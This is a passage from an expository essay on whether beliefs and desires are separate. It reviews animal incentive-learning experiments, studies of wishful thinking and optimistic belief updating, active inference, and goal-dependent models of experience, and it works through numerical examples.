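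Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with a formula that adds the natural logarithm of κ, a factor representing the state of the brain, to the learned value. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the result equals the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and the appetite for salt raises κ to 20, whose logarithm is about 3, the result is about 1, and a repulsive cue becomes attractive. The formula works only if κ rises for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, so the rat needs a record of which lever goes with which taste. Robinson and Berridge accept this and conclude that the rats remembered the salty sensation separately from how unpleasant it had been.

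This is the clearest case of independent change among these experiments. The rats expected the same thing to follow the lever, but its value to them reversed within a day. Still, the rats were not calculating expected utility in any ordinary sense, because gnawing a metal lever had never brought them salt. Three-quarters of them had earlier learned to expect sugar pellets after another lever, and all had learned to approach the lever that signalled sugar water. Robinson and Berridge grant that this training may have made the rats more easily attracted to levers, though it did not attract them to the lever that signalled no liquid.

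### Why salt worked at once and pellets did not

Dickinson and Balleine's explanation is that needs affect behaviour in two ways. A cue that predicts food or drink regardless of what the animal does, like the bell for Pavlov's dogs, motivates the animal according to its current needs, without further experience. When an animal acts to get a particular result, it relies on the value it has stored for that result, which changes only through incentive learning. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found some support for this in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*. A drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped a food cue from making rats work harder, but incentive learning did not depend on dopamine in the same way.

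The two routes do not correspond neatly to cues and acts. Robinson and Berridge cite a 1968 experiment in which salt-deficient rats immediately pressed more on a lever that had earlier given them salt. Balleine and his colleagues found both kinds of response in the same animals. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, either a lever press then a chain pull or the reverse, and rewarded them with sugar water in a single session. Half received a nauseating injection immediately afterwards, and the others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, in a test without reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again after the illness reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

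So distance from the reward seems to matter. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that the brain makes at least two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how well things are going, which the animal learns from experience and can apply to the early steps of a plan. The others concern particular bodily events, such as a salty taste, and inborn circuits respond to these predictions according to what the body needs. The specific predictions fade quickly when there is a delay or a distraction. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt followed at once, whereas a rat that pressed for pellets still had to walk to the food tray and open its flap.

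The essay retells a story about Dickinson. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some watermelon in his mouth. Balleine's rats behaved similarly. Those trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to the food. The proposal fits both cases, but its author devised it to explain results like these, so they are not an independent test of it.

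### Reward as the repair of a deficit

None of this specifies how a bodily need should set the value of a mouthful of salt. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a rule in 2014. The body has an ideal level h* for each thing it regulates, such as salt, water and temperature. An animal's drive, D, measures how far its actual levels h are from the ideal:

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how the needs combine and how steeply the drive rises with the size of a deficit. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

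r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose salt is the only need, its ideal level is 10, and the exponents make the drive D equal to the squared distance from 10. A very salty mouthful adds 2 units. If a rat is already at 10, the mouthful raises the drive from 0 to 4, so its reward is −4. If the rat is at 6, the mouthful lowers the drive from 16 to 4, so its reward is 12. A rat that remembers which lever goes with salt and calculates the reward from its present state would avoid the lever at 10 and approach it at 6. A rat that had stored the −4 as a learned value would keep avoiding the lever even at 6.

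Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal seeking such rewards also keeps its body stable, provided it discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1. Adding up the rewards over time gives

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can increase the total on the left only by reducing the later drives on the right.

In this theory, the reward of a mouthful is a state-dependent utility, but it follows from a fixed rule about the body. Because digestion is slow, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the animal uses taste to estimate what a food will do to its body. An animal that mistook saccharin for sugar would then find it rewarding even though it has no calories. The condition of the body has a constant utility, while the value of a particular food depends on a belief about what it will do to the body, as the value of a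 swim depends on a belief in Jeffrey's theory. The model specifies the reward but not when an animal will recalculate it, so it does not explain why a rat full of water keeps pressing for a drink.

### One chair, two purposes

Brain scans offer another way to look for the separation, because an experimenter can change a person's goal with an instruction. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked volunteers to imagine crashing a cargo plane on a desert island. The volunteers rated 120 everyday objects for how useful each would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair burns well but makes a poor anchor, and a safe is the reverse. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The next day, in a scanner, the volunteers imagined using the objects for one goal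 or the other, and sometimes chose between two of them. The analysis covered 30 people.

Their choices followed usefulness for the current goal and were unrelated to usefulness for the other goal or to price. As they chose, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that earlier studies had linked to value, rose with how much more useful the chosen object was for the current goal. When people only imagined using the objects, similarly useful objects produced more similar patterns of activity in that region and others near it. In the visual areas towards the back of the brain, an object produced a similar pattern whatever the goal. One would expect these results if the brain kept a stable record of what an object is and calculated its value separately.

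The contrast between the two parts of the brain is less sharp than the paper's abstract suggests. Some visual areas also had patterns that reflected usefulness for the current goal. Overall activity in those areas also rose with usefulness for the other goal and with price. Castegnetti and his co-authors suggest this may be because valuable objects attract attention. Using patterns in the prefrontal cortex, a program trained to tell useful from useless objects under one goal could also do so under the other, but in the ventromedial region it was right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

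An object's "usefulness" in this experiment depends on people's beliefs about it as well as on what they want. Someone who learned that a wooden chair was fireproof would rate it lower without wanting a fire any less. The prefrontal signal therefore corresponds to the expected utility of using the object, and the experiment did not look for a separate signal of how much people wanted to leave the island. It also did not test the more radical theory in Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, that goals help determine which situations an agent tells apart.

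## People whose wishes affect their beliefs, 1982 onward

When the rats suddenly wanted salt, their record of what followed the lever stayed the same. Independent change also requires that a person's wants not alter her beliefs. A smoker who dreads lung cancer should not think it less likely because she dreads it. Storing beliefs and wants separately in the brain wouldn't guarantee this, since one system can still influence the other.

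### Looking, interpreting and remembering

A want could affect a belief by influencing what a person looks at, how she interprets what she sees, or what she remembers afterwards.

Under standard decision theory, people's wants should guide what they look at, because information that could not improve a choice has no value. Castelfranchi (2016), in *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge*, argues more generally that knowledge gets its value from the goals it serves. An animal that looks only for berries may miss a nearby spring, but its beliefs still depend on what it has found.

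A person who updates by Bayes's rule also can't make herself more hopeful on average by choosing what evidence to look at. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.25 chance that she has inherited a disease, and a test would settle the question. If she takes the test, there is a 0.25 chance that her probability will rise to 1 and a 0.75 chance that it will fall to 0, so on average it will still be 0.25. She can avoid bad news by refusing the test, but her probability will then stay at 0.25.

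Interpretation and memory are different, because Bayes's rule does not use utilities. If the woman takes an ambiguous symptom to be harmless because she wants to be healthy, her wish has changed the weight she gives the evidence. Forgetting can also change that weight. An investor who has had ten gains and ten losses, but has forgotten half the losses, will estimate her chance of a gain as 10/15 instead of 10/20. She could correct this by counting each remembered loss twice, but only if she knew she had forgotten half her losses.

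### Fear and anticipation

George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early economic model of people whose wishes affect their beliefs in 1982. According to Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), workers in the model choose beliefs that reduce their discomfort from fear. A worker has accurate beliefs when she chooses an industry, and she knows that once she works there she will underestimate its hazards and may not pay for safety equipment.

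Suppose a worker faces a 0.1 probability of an accident that would cost her 100, and equipment costing 4 would prevent it. The equipment is worth buying because it saves her 10 on average, and she would buy it if she estimated the risk at above 0.04. But if fear has driven her estimate down to 0.02, she won't buy it. If she foresees this when she compares jobs, she will count the danger as a cost of 10, although the equipment could have reduced it to 4.

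In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy included anticipation in the utility function, so that how well off a person is today depends partly on what she believes about tomorrow. Suppose that while the woman with the possible disease thinks she has it with probability p, her distress is 16p². Without the test, p stays at 0.25 and her distress is 16 × 0.25² = 1. With the test, her distress is 16 if the news is bad and 0 if it is good, for an average of 0.25 × 16 = 4. She is therefore better off not knowing, unless the result would lead her to better choices worth more than 3 units of distress. If her distress were 16p, it would average 4 with or without the test, and she would have no reason to avoid it.

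According to Brunnermeier and Parker, Caplin and Leahy later found that such feelings cause problems for expected utility theory when people decide whether to get information. The woman's case suggests that these problems arise because the standard formula weights each outcome in proportion to its probability, so it cannot produce a term like 16p² unless the belief itself counts as part of the outcome.

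Some people seem to avoid tests for this reason. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) cite a 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey in which people at risk of Huntington's disease were optimistic about their health but reluctant to take the test. As Engelmann and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that a wish to feel better caused the optimism. A person can care about her beliefs, as the woman does, without distorting them.

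### Why a little optimism pays

Brunnermeier and Parker's theory explains why people might distort their beliefs. A person enjoys looking forward to good things, so optimism makes her happier now. But she also acts on her beliefs, so optimism leads to worse choices. Her "optimal expectations" are the probabilities that give her the highest average well-being over her life. When she makes a choice in one period and receives the result in the next, her well-being is

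W = ½ × (expected utility by her own probabilities + expected utility by the true probabilities)

The first term is her happiness while she looks forward to the result, and the second is what she will get on average. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that an unconscious process does this calculation and sets her beliefs, and that she is unaware of any bias.

Suppose a woman with £100 can invest any part of it in a friend's café. The café has a 0.6 chance of doubling her stake, and otherwise she loses it. Her utility for having £m is 100 × ln(m / 100), so an extra pound matters less to her the more she has, and keeping her £100 has a utility of 0. If she believes that the café will succeed with probability q, and q is at least 0.5, the stake that looks best to her is £100 × (2q − 1).

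| Her belief | Her stake | Utility she looks forward to | Utility she gets on average | Well-being (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | £20 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 0.61 | £22 | 2.44 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| 0.62 | £24 | 2.91 | 1.93 | 2.42 |
| 0.70 | £40 | 8.23 | −0.24 | 3.99 |
| 0.82 | £64 | 22.18 | −11.18 | 5.50 |
| 0.90 | £80 | 36.81 | −29.11 | 3.85 |

When her belief rises from 0.60 to 0.61, she gains 0.43 in anticipation and loses only 0.02 from choosing a worse stake. A belief of 0.62 roughly doubles the gain, to 0.89, but quadruples the loss, to 0.08. The loss starts small because £20 is the best stake, and stakes close to it are almost as good. The loss then grows faster than the gain, and her well-being is highest when her belief in the café is about 0.82.

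A woman who starts with a probability of 0.82 and then updates by Bayes's rule does not violate Savage's theory. But her beliefs depend on her utilities, because what she hopes to gain determined her starting probability. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory is harder to reconcile with Harsanyi's common prior. In their model of an asset market, people who are identical in every other way come to hold different beliefs, so some buy the risky asset and others bet against it.

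The theory also makes a testable prediction. Beliefs should be more accurate when mistakes have worse consequences, and less accurate when there is more to hope for or dread.

### Good news and bad news

The best-known experiment on optimistic learning is by Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*. They asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. After each estimate, the participants saw the average probability for people like them. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again. In the paper's example, where the average probability of cancer is 30%, someone who first estimated 40% lowers the estimate to 31%, while someone who first estimated 10% raises it only to 14%.

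Sharot and colleagues measured how strongly each participant's change in estimate depended on the gap between the first estimate and the average. The slope was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and it was steeper for good news in all 19 people. The participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so any bias came from interpretation, not memory.

Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the pattern is a statistical artefact. A person's own risk may reasonably differ from the average, since she knows about her habits and her family. By Bayes's rule, her odds of a misfortune are the average odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly this personal evidence points towards the misfortune. If a woman's healthy way of life gives her a ratio of 0.5, and she learns that the average risk is 30%, she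 should put her own risk at about 18%.

| Average risk she had assumed | Her own risk before | Her own risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 17.6% | 15.7 points down |
| 10% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 12.4 points up |

In both cases she was wrong about the average by 20 points and corrected her estimate exactly as Bayes's rule requires, yet she changed it more after the good news. The measure that Sharot and colleagues used would make her look even more biased, because her first estimate was only 3.3 points from the 30% in the good-news case but 24.7 points from it in the bad-news case.

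Shah and colleagues ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Their argument also implies that people should look pessimistic about rare pleasant events, and they found this too, according to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the artefact occurs only when likelihood ratios are below 1, as in most of the cases that Shah and colleagues simulated. The ratio averaged 1.12 among 32 of Garrett and Sharot's earlier participants, which is not reliably different from 1. This average is weaker evidence than it seems, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 have opposite effects but average 1.25. Garrett and Sharot also found that those participants were closer to a perfect Bayesian after good news than after bad, which is a better reply.

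Garrett and Sharot also criticised the pleasant events that Shah and colleagues used. Shah and colleagues had invented the statistics for them. Some of the events, such as receiving a present at some point in life, are also almost certain, so good news could hardly raise anyone's estimate. Garrett and Sharot therefore asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and used the answers as the averages in a new experiment. They report optimistic updating for both pleasant and unpleasant events. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), they had already conceded part of the criticism, finding that prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry when people estimated the population's risks, but not when they estimated their own.

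The matter remains unsettled. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people commonly revise their beliefs less than Bayes's rule requires, and gives reasons to doubt much of the evidence for optimism. A 2022 study reported the asymmetry even for events people didn't care about, which would mean wishes could not be the cause, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure to replicate that result.

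The design is a problem because news counts as good when the person's first estimate was too high, and that estimate also affects how far a perfectly rational person would move. Experimenters can't vary whether participants want to avoid cancer, so they can't separate the two effects that way.

### Electric shocks and tilted patterns

Engelmann and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling which answer people would want to be true. In their first experiment, 60 participants in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some blocks of trials, a left tilt meant a one-third chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn them money.

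Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The gap was largest for the patterns that were hardest to judge, at about 8 percentage points. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | How much less accurate people were about unwelcome patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | One tilted pattern, with shocks | 4 points |
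| 2 | 221 | One tilted pattern, with losses | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Eight tilted patterns in a row, with losses | 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more dots are red or blue, with losses | 8 points |

These results are much better evidence of wishful thinking than the studies of misfortunes, because the same tilt was welcome in one block and unwelcome in another. They also suggest that the bias involves more than where people direct their attention. No matter where a Bayesian directs her attention, her average belief that she has seen a dangerous pattern must equal the true frequency, which was 50%. In the first experiment, where participants also stated their confidence, their average belief was 48.57%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

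The wish to insure against a loss doesn't explain why people were less accurate about unwelcome patterns. A payment for accuracy is a bet, so people might use their answers as insurance, as Mr. Smith did with his bets. Someone afraid of losing money could name the unwelcome pattern so that a loss would at least come with a bonus. But that would make people more accurate about unwelcome patterns.

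Hedging may matter more when people stand to gain. In a fifth experiment, all 600 participants had the same possible earnings, described to half of them as losses and to the other half as gains. Those who faced losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while those who faced gains leaned about 5 points the other way, towards the answer that they had won nothing. This reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who said they liked risk, which fits the idea that the others were hedging. Wishful thinking may be mainly a response to threats, although most of the earlier laboratory studies, which had mixed results, offered people something to gain.

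Engelmann and colleagues began with a model much like Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which the size of the bias is

2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the shock or loss is, q is its probability after an unwelcome pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating it. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard the evidence is to distort. The bias should shrink as M rises and grow in proportion to Z.

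Neither prediction was well supported. In their first three experiments, Engelmann and colleagues multiplied the accuracy payment by between 20 and 200. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they were no more accurate and no less wishful. In the second experiment, where a correct answer could earn £8, the bias cost people about 87 pence on average in a trial with an unwelcome pattern. A very large λ could explain these results, because M would then hardly matter, but it wouldn't explain why Z had so little effect. Increasing the loss from 10 pence to £5 raised the bias by only about 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

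Payment did make a difference when people could get better evidence by making an effort. In the dot task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. A higher payment reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who never did. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking.

Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how ambiguous the evidence is, but no further. If so, paying people for accuracy improves their beliefs by making them look at the evidence more carefully, not by making them interpret what they have seen more honestly.

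### Counting beliefs among the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can reply that people with wishful beliefs still maximise it. If they want peace of mind as well as health and money, their beliefs are part of the outcomes, and a model that leaves them out describes the outcomes too coarsely, as in Savage's picnic example.

This works well for the woman who refuses the test. The outcomes include a month spent thinking she has a 0.25 chance of the disease, with a utility of −1, and a month spent certain she has it, with a utility of −16. By the formula, refusing the test has the higher expected utility if the result would not help her. Her belief still follows her evidence, though she has chosen not to get more.

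The reply is less successful for the woman with the café. It describes her choices, since £64 is the best stake for someone with a belief of 0.82, and 0.82 is the belief that maximizes her well-being. But the calculation that leads to 0.82 uses the true probability of 0.6, which she does not believe. To weigh the two beliefs against each other, she would have to know that the café's real chance was 0.6, and then she could no longer sincerely believe in 0.82. Her belief is therefore not an act in the decision theorist's sense, and something in her brain has to respond to the true probability even though she herself does not.

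Even as a description, the reply needs limits, because if a modeller may attach any utility to any belief, every bias will count as optimal. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this by stating exactly what beliefs are supposed to maximise. But when Engelmann and colleagues tested the trade-off between comfort and accuracy, it did not respond to money as such a theory predicts. Their experiments are much stronger evidence that fear biases interpretation than that the bias is the best compromise.

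The reply also gives up the idea that beliefs depend on evidence alone, and beliefs that depend on wishes too are less useful to other people. If a friend who has not invested in the café asks the woman how likely it is to succeed, she will say 0.82. To recover the 0.6, the friend would have to know how much she has to gain from its success and how much she enjoys looking forward to it.

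## Models that merge goals with the picture of the world, 2009 onward

The woman who was too hopeful about her friend's café had distorted beliefs, but a modeller could still write down her probabilities and utilities separately. Two proposals drop this separation from the model. In active inference, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed since about 2009, goals take the form of expectations. In the theory of Amir and colleagues, goals determine what counts as a situation.

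### Acting to make a prediction come true

In active inference, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. If the input differs from the prediction, the brain can revise the prediction, or the body can act until the input matches. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026), in *Active inference and speech motor control*, describe someone in a park who takes an approaching shape for a dog, notices that it looks like a fox, and changes her mind. When she reaches for a cup, she acts to fulfil a prediction instead of revising it. Her brain predicts how her muscles and joints would feel if she were holding the cup, and reflexes move her arm until they feel that way.

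Yon and colleagues explain that, on this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later and so expects to press the lever. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston wrote in 2015 that desired outcomes are "simply those that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain".

To choose between plans, the agent calculates a quantity called expected free energy and takes the plan with the lowest value. In the form that *Mind Dreamer* (2026) gives, with slightly different symbols,

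G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − Σ Q(o | plan) × ln C(o)

Here o is a possible observation, and Q(o | plan) is the probability the agent assigns to o if it follows the plan. C is a second probability distribution, called the prior preferences, which gives high values to observations the agent prefers. The sum is the plan's pragmatic value, which is higher when the plan is more likely to lead to preferred observations. The information gain, or epistemic value, is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about the state of the world.

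### Turning utilities into probabilities

Suppose an animal can find a large meal, a small meal or nothing, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A modeller turns these utilities into a distribution C by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total, 11.107.

| Outcome | Utility | e to that power | Preference, C | ln C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
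| Small meal | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

Every number in the last column is the utility minus 2.408. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so averaging ln C ranks plans exactly as expected utility does, and the pragmatic half of the formula is ordinary expected utility in a different notation.

The other half can change the choice. Suppose patch A yields the large meal in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, while patch B always yields the small meal. If the animal assigns a probability of 0.4 to a wet season, A has an expected utility of 0.8 and B has 1, so an animal that maximises expected utility goes to B. But visiting A would also reveal whether the season is wet.

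| | Average of ln C | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to patch A | −1.608 | 0.673 | 0.935 |
| Go to patch B | −1.408 | 0 | 1.408 |

The animal goes to A because A has the lower expected free energy. In Good's theorem, information is worth only what it adds to later choices, so it would be worth nothing on the last day of the season, but the formula here still counts it. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) describes this information term as an especially salient difference from the usual models of decisions under uncertainty.

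The unit of utility also stops being arbitrary in active inference. If the modeller multiplies all three utilities by 4, the gap between the patches grows from 0.2 to 0.8, which is more than the information is worth, and the animal goes to B. In standard theory this multiplication would not change the choice. Active inference adds a preference for learning, which has less influence when the utilities are scaled up. A modeller who prefers the terms of standard theory could say that the animal has a utility for information.

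*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) also gives the agent preferences about its own beliefs and a penalty for revising them. Such an agent resembles the woman who refused a medical test to protect her peace of mind.

### Whether only one kind of state is left

An animal considering patch A has two distributions over meals. Its prediction is 0.4 for the large meal, 0 for the small one and 0.6 for nothing. Its preferences are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The expected free energy of going to A is a measure of how far the prediction diverges from the preferences:

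0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.665) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.090) = 0.935

*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) calls this divergence the risk. The general formula adds a term for ambiguous observations, which is zero here because the season determines the meal. If the animal's preferences copied its predictions, the divergence would be zero for both patches, and the animal would have no reason to choose one over the other. The same paper describes having no preferences about something as "liking whatever we predict will happen".

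Evidence also affects the two distributions differently. After a run of dry seasons, the animal should lower its probability of finding a large meal at A, but its preference for a large meal stays at 0.665. A probability that the agent never revises in response to evidence functions as a utility. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that prior preferences usually remain constant throughout a simulation, and that the literature uses the same symbol for them and for the model's predictions, although the two are usually unequal.

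The claim that desires are beliefs is partly a matter of wording. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), researchers in the field use "belief" and "probability distribution" interchangeably, so anything they write as a distribution becomes a belief. Friston suggested in 2019 that explanations of behaviour were being left with fewer and fewer separate constructs as the theory absorbed them, expected utility included. But *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-authored, states that the theory "explicitly preserves" the classical structure, with beliefs about hidden states and desires as preferences over observations.

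The new notation also doesn't explain where an agent's goals come from. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) observes that active inference is meant to replace reward with preferences, but that researchers have largely overlooked how to specify those preferences.

### The hand and the mug

Having two distributions helps an agent choose a plan, but Yon, Heyes and Press aimed their objection mainly at accounts in which a single prediction also drives the movement. Those accounts rely on precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to the evidence from the senses. Suppose a woman's brain predicts that her hand is on a mug 40 cm away, while her senses report that it has not moved. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the evidence, her brain's estimate of the hand's position is

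(9 × 40 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 36 cm

The prediction hardly changes, so the hand has to move to make it true. With the weights reversed, the estimate is 4 cm, which is fairly accurate but gives her brain little reason to move her hand. More weight for the prediction always means less for the evidence, so the same state cannot drive the hand and track it at once. Yet people do both. Yon and colleagues point out that people who are guiding a reach by sight correct it on the way if something disturbs it.

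Two more cases come from psychiatry. People with addictions may feel a strong compulsion to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases show that people can want something without expecting pleasure from it, which a theory with only predictions has trouble describing. They are less decisive against a theory with separate preferences, which could treat the urge as a preference.

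The philosopher Colin Klein had raised a related problem in 2018. An agent's belief that a state is likely, no matter how likely, doesn't explain why the agent would act to bring the state about instead of revising its prediction when the state fails to appear.

One reply to Klein is that some predictions have priority over others. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call these "first priors". On the usual account they are innate and concern the conditions a body needs to stay alive. An animal cannot get used to being starved the way it gets used to a new smell, so it has to act. This answers Klein for hunger and cold, but the predictions it relies on resist evidence and move the body, which is how Hume's followers would describe desires.

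Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied with a model that has two kinds of error. As Bradshaw and colleagues describe it, a lower level compares the state the agent expected with the state it is in, to keep its beliefs up to date while it moves. A higher level compares the outcome the agent expects from an action with the outcome it desires, which produces the intention to act. The reply works because it restores the distinction between beliefs and desires. Yon and colleagues had invited a solution of this kind in 2020, and warned that it would mean giving up the hope of explaining everything with one kind of state. Press, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which treats the challenge as answered.

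Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still argues that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. He starts from creatures such as bacteria, which can't postpone an action and so need no desire to act. But a honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before it flies off. Once an animal can wait, something has to determine whether it acts at all. Krupnik says this is the animal's confidence that a plan will bring about a state it prefers, and that its feelings about how things are going raise or lower that confidence.

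Confidence of this kind seems closer to expected utility than to utility. A prisoner may long to be free but have no confidence in any escape plan. Krupnik allows general desires that don't depend on what the surroundings permit, and traces them to a basic preference for continuing to exist as the agent one is. But then he needs the preference to explain what the prisoner wants and her lack of confidence to explain why she stays in her cell.

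The best evidence for a state that serves as both belief and goal comes from experiments on speech. When people talk into a microphone and hear their own voice through headphones, altered so that "head" sounds more like "had", they shift their vowel the other way. People also tend to drift towards the pronunciation of whoever they are talking with. Bradshaw and her colleagues had people speak in time with a partner and altered both voices. Speakers corrected their own vowel less when the correction moved it away from the partner's altered vowel than when it moved it closer. Bradshaw and her colleagues conclude that people use the same prediction of how a vowel sounds both to hear others and as a target for their own speech.

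If they are right, hearing someone else changes what a speaker aims for, although her reasons for speaking may stay the same. Yon and colleagues had accepted that some levels of the brain might not distinguish belief from desire, and denied only that this could be true of every level.

### The same mathematics with utility left in

The step from 2, 1 and 0 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 doesn't belong to active inference alone. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use it to describe an agent that has too little time to examine every option. The agent begins with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x, which reflects habit or prior knowledge. Deliberation changes this to P(x), and the agent tries to maximise

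Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from where it started, and a larger α reduces the penalty for that movement. The best choice probabilities are proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

Ortega and colleagues also describe a procedure that produces these probabilities. The agent draws an option at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far that option falls short of the best. If it rejects the option, it draws again. When α is 1, an agent choosing among the three options always accepts the large meal if it draws it, accepts the small one with probability 0.368 and accepts going without a meal with probability 0.135. If it is equally likely to draw each option, it ends up with the large meal 66.5% of the time, the small one 24.5% and no meal 9%.

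The numbers are the same as before, but they are now frequencies of choice, and utility is still a separate part of the model. The agent takes the large meal 98% of the time if α rises to 4, and chooses by habit alone if α is 0.

An observer who saw only these frequencies could not tell whether the agent had utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and no habits, or had no preference between the meals and a habit of choosing them in those proportions. Giving the agent more time to deliberate would distinguish the two cases, because an agent with preferences would choose the large meal more often, while one with only habits would choose as before. Wanting remains distinct from habit and expectation when utilities are written as probabilities, although the notation makes them easy to confuse.

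Ortega and colleagues question the usual view that probabilities and utilities are unrelated. They treat a difference in utility as a difference in how hard it is to find an acceptable option by random search, measured as the logarithm of a probability. But anyone who sets up a decision problem in their theory still has to supply both a probability distribution Q and a utility function U.

### When goals determine what counts as one situation

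All these models begin with a list of possible states or observations, such as wet and dry, or large and small meals. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on active inference, remarks that the theory covers beliefs and preferences but explains little about how the mind sorts things into categories. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon make this sorting depend on goals.

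The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that only particular things are real, such as the cup on the table or the heat felt from a fire. In his view, people call different objects "cups" because any of them will do for someone who wants a drink, not because they share an underlying nature.

Amir and colleagues define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations. For example, a rat in a maze might turn left, meet a wall, turn right and smell food. An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, gives each possible experience a probability. A goal is a ranking of the resulting probability distributions. A telic state, from the Greek *telos*, or end, is a set of distributions that rank equally under the agent's goal.

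Suppose a woman can walk to the park by six routes. If she only wants to get there, the routes are equivalent and she needs only one telic state. If she would also like coffee on the way, the streets are the same but she needs two telic states, one for the routes that pass her favourite café and one for the rest.

Learning, in this theory, means changing the policy so as to reduce the statistical divergence between it and a desired telic state. Suppose two of the six routes pass the café and the woman has been choosing among all six at random, so she passes it a third of the time. If any policy that takes her past it at least 80% of the time would satisfy her, the divergence is

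0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.333) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.667) = 0.46

The divergence falls to 0.09 when she passes the café on 60% of her walks, and to zero at 80%. The rule uses only the distance between how she behaves and how she would like to behave, with no separate reward for each street corner.

Amir and colleagues demonstrate the idea with a simulated agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and aims to finish near a point on the left or on the right. The agent's policy can differ from its default only by a limited amount. When the right-hand target moves further out, no policy within that limit leads there. The agent can still get there if it adds an intermediate state, learns to reach that, and starts again from its new policy. The simulation shows that the mathematics works in a simple case, but it isn't evidence about animals.

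The evidence comes from earlier studies. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, cells that mark an animal's location respond more to places that are goals. In a neighbouring region, cells once thought to supply a fixed grid of coordinates adjust to the animal's current goal. Parts of the prefrontal cortex carry information about value mixed with information about the layout of a task.

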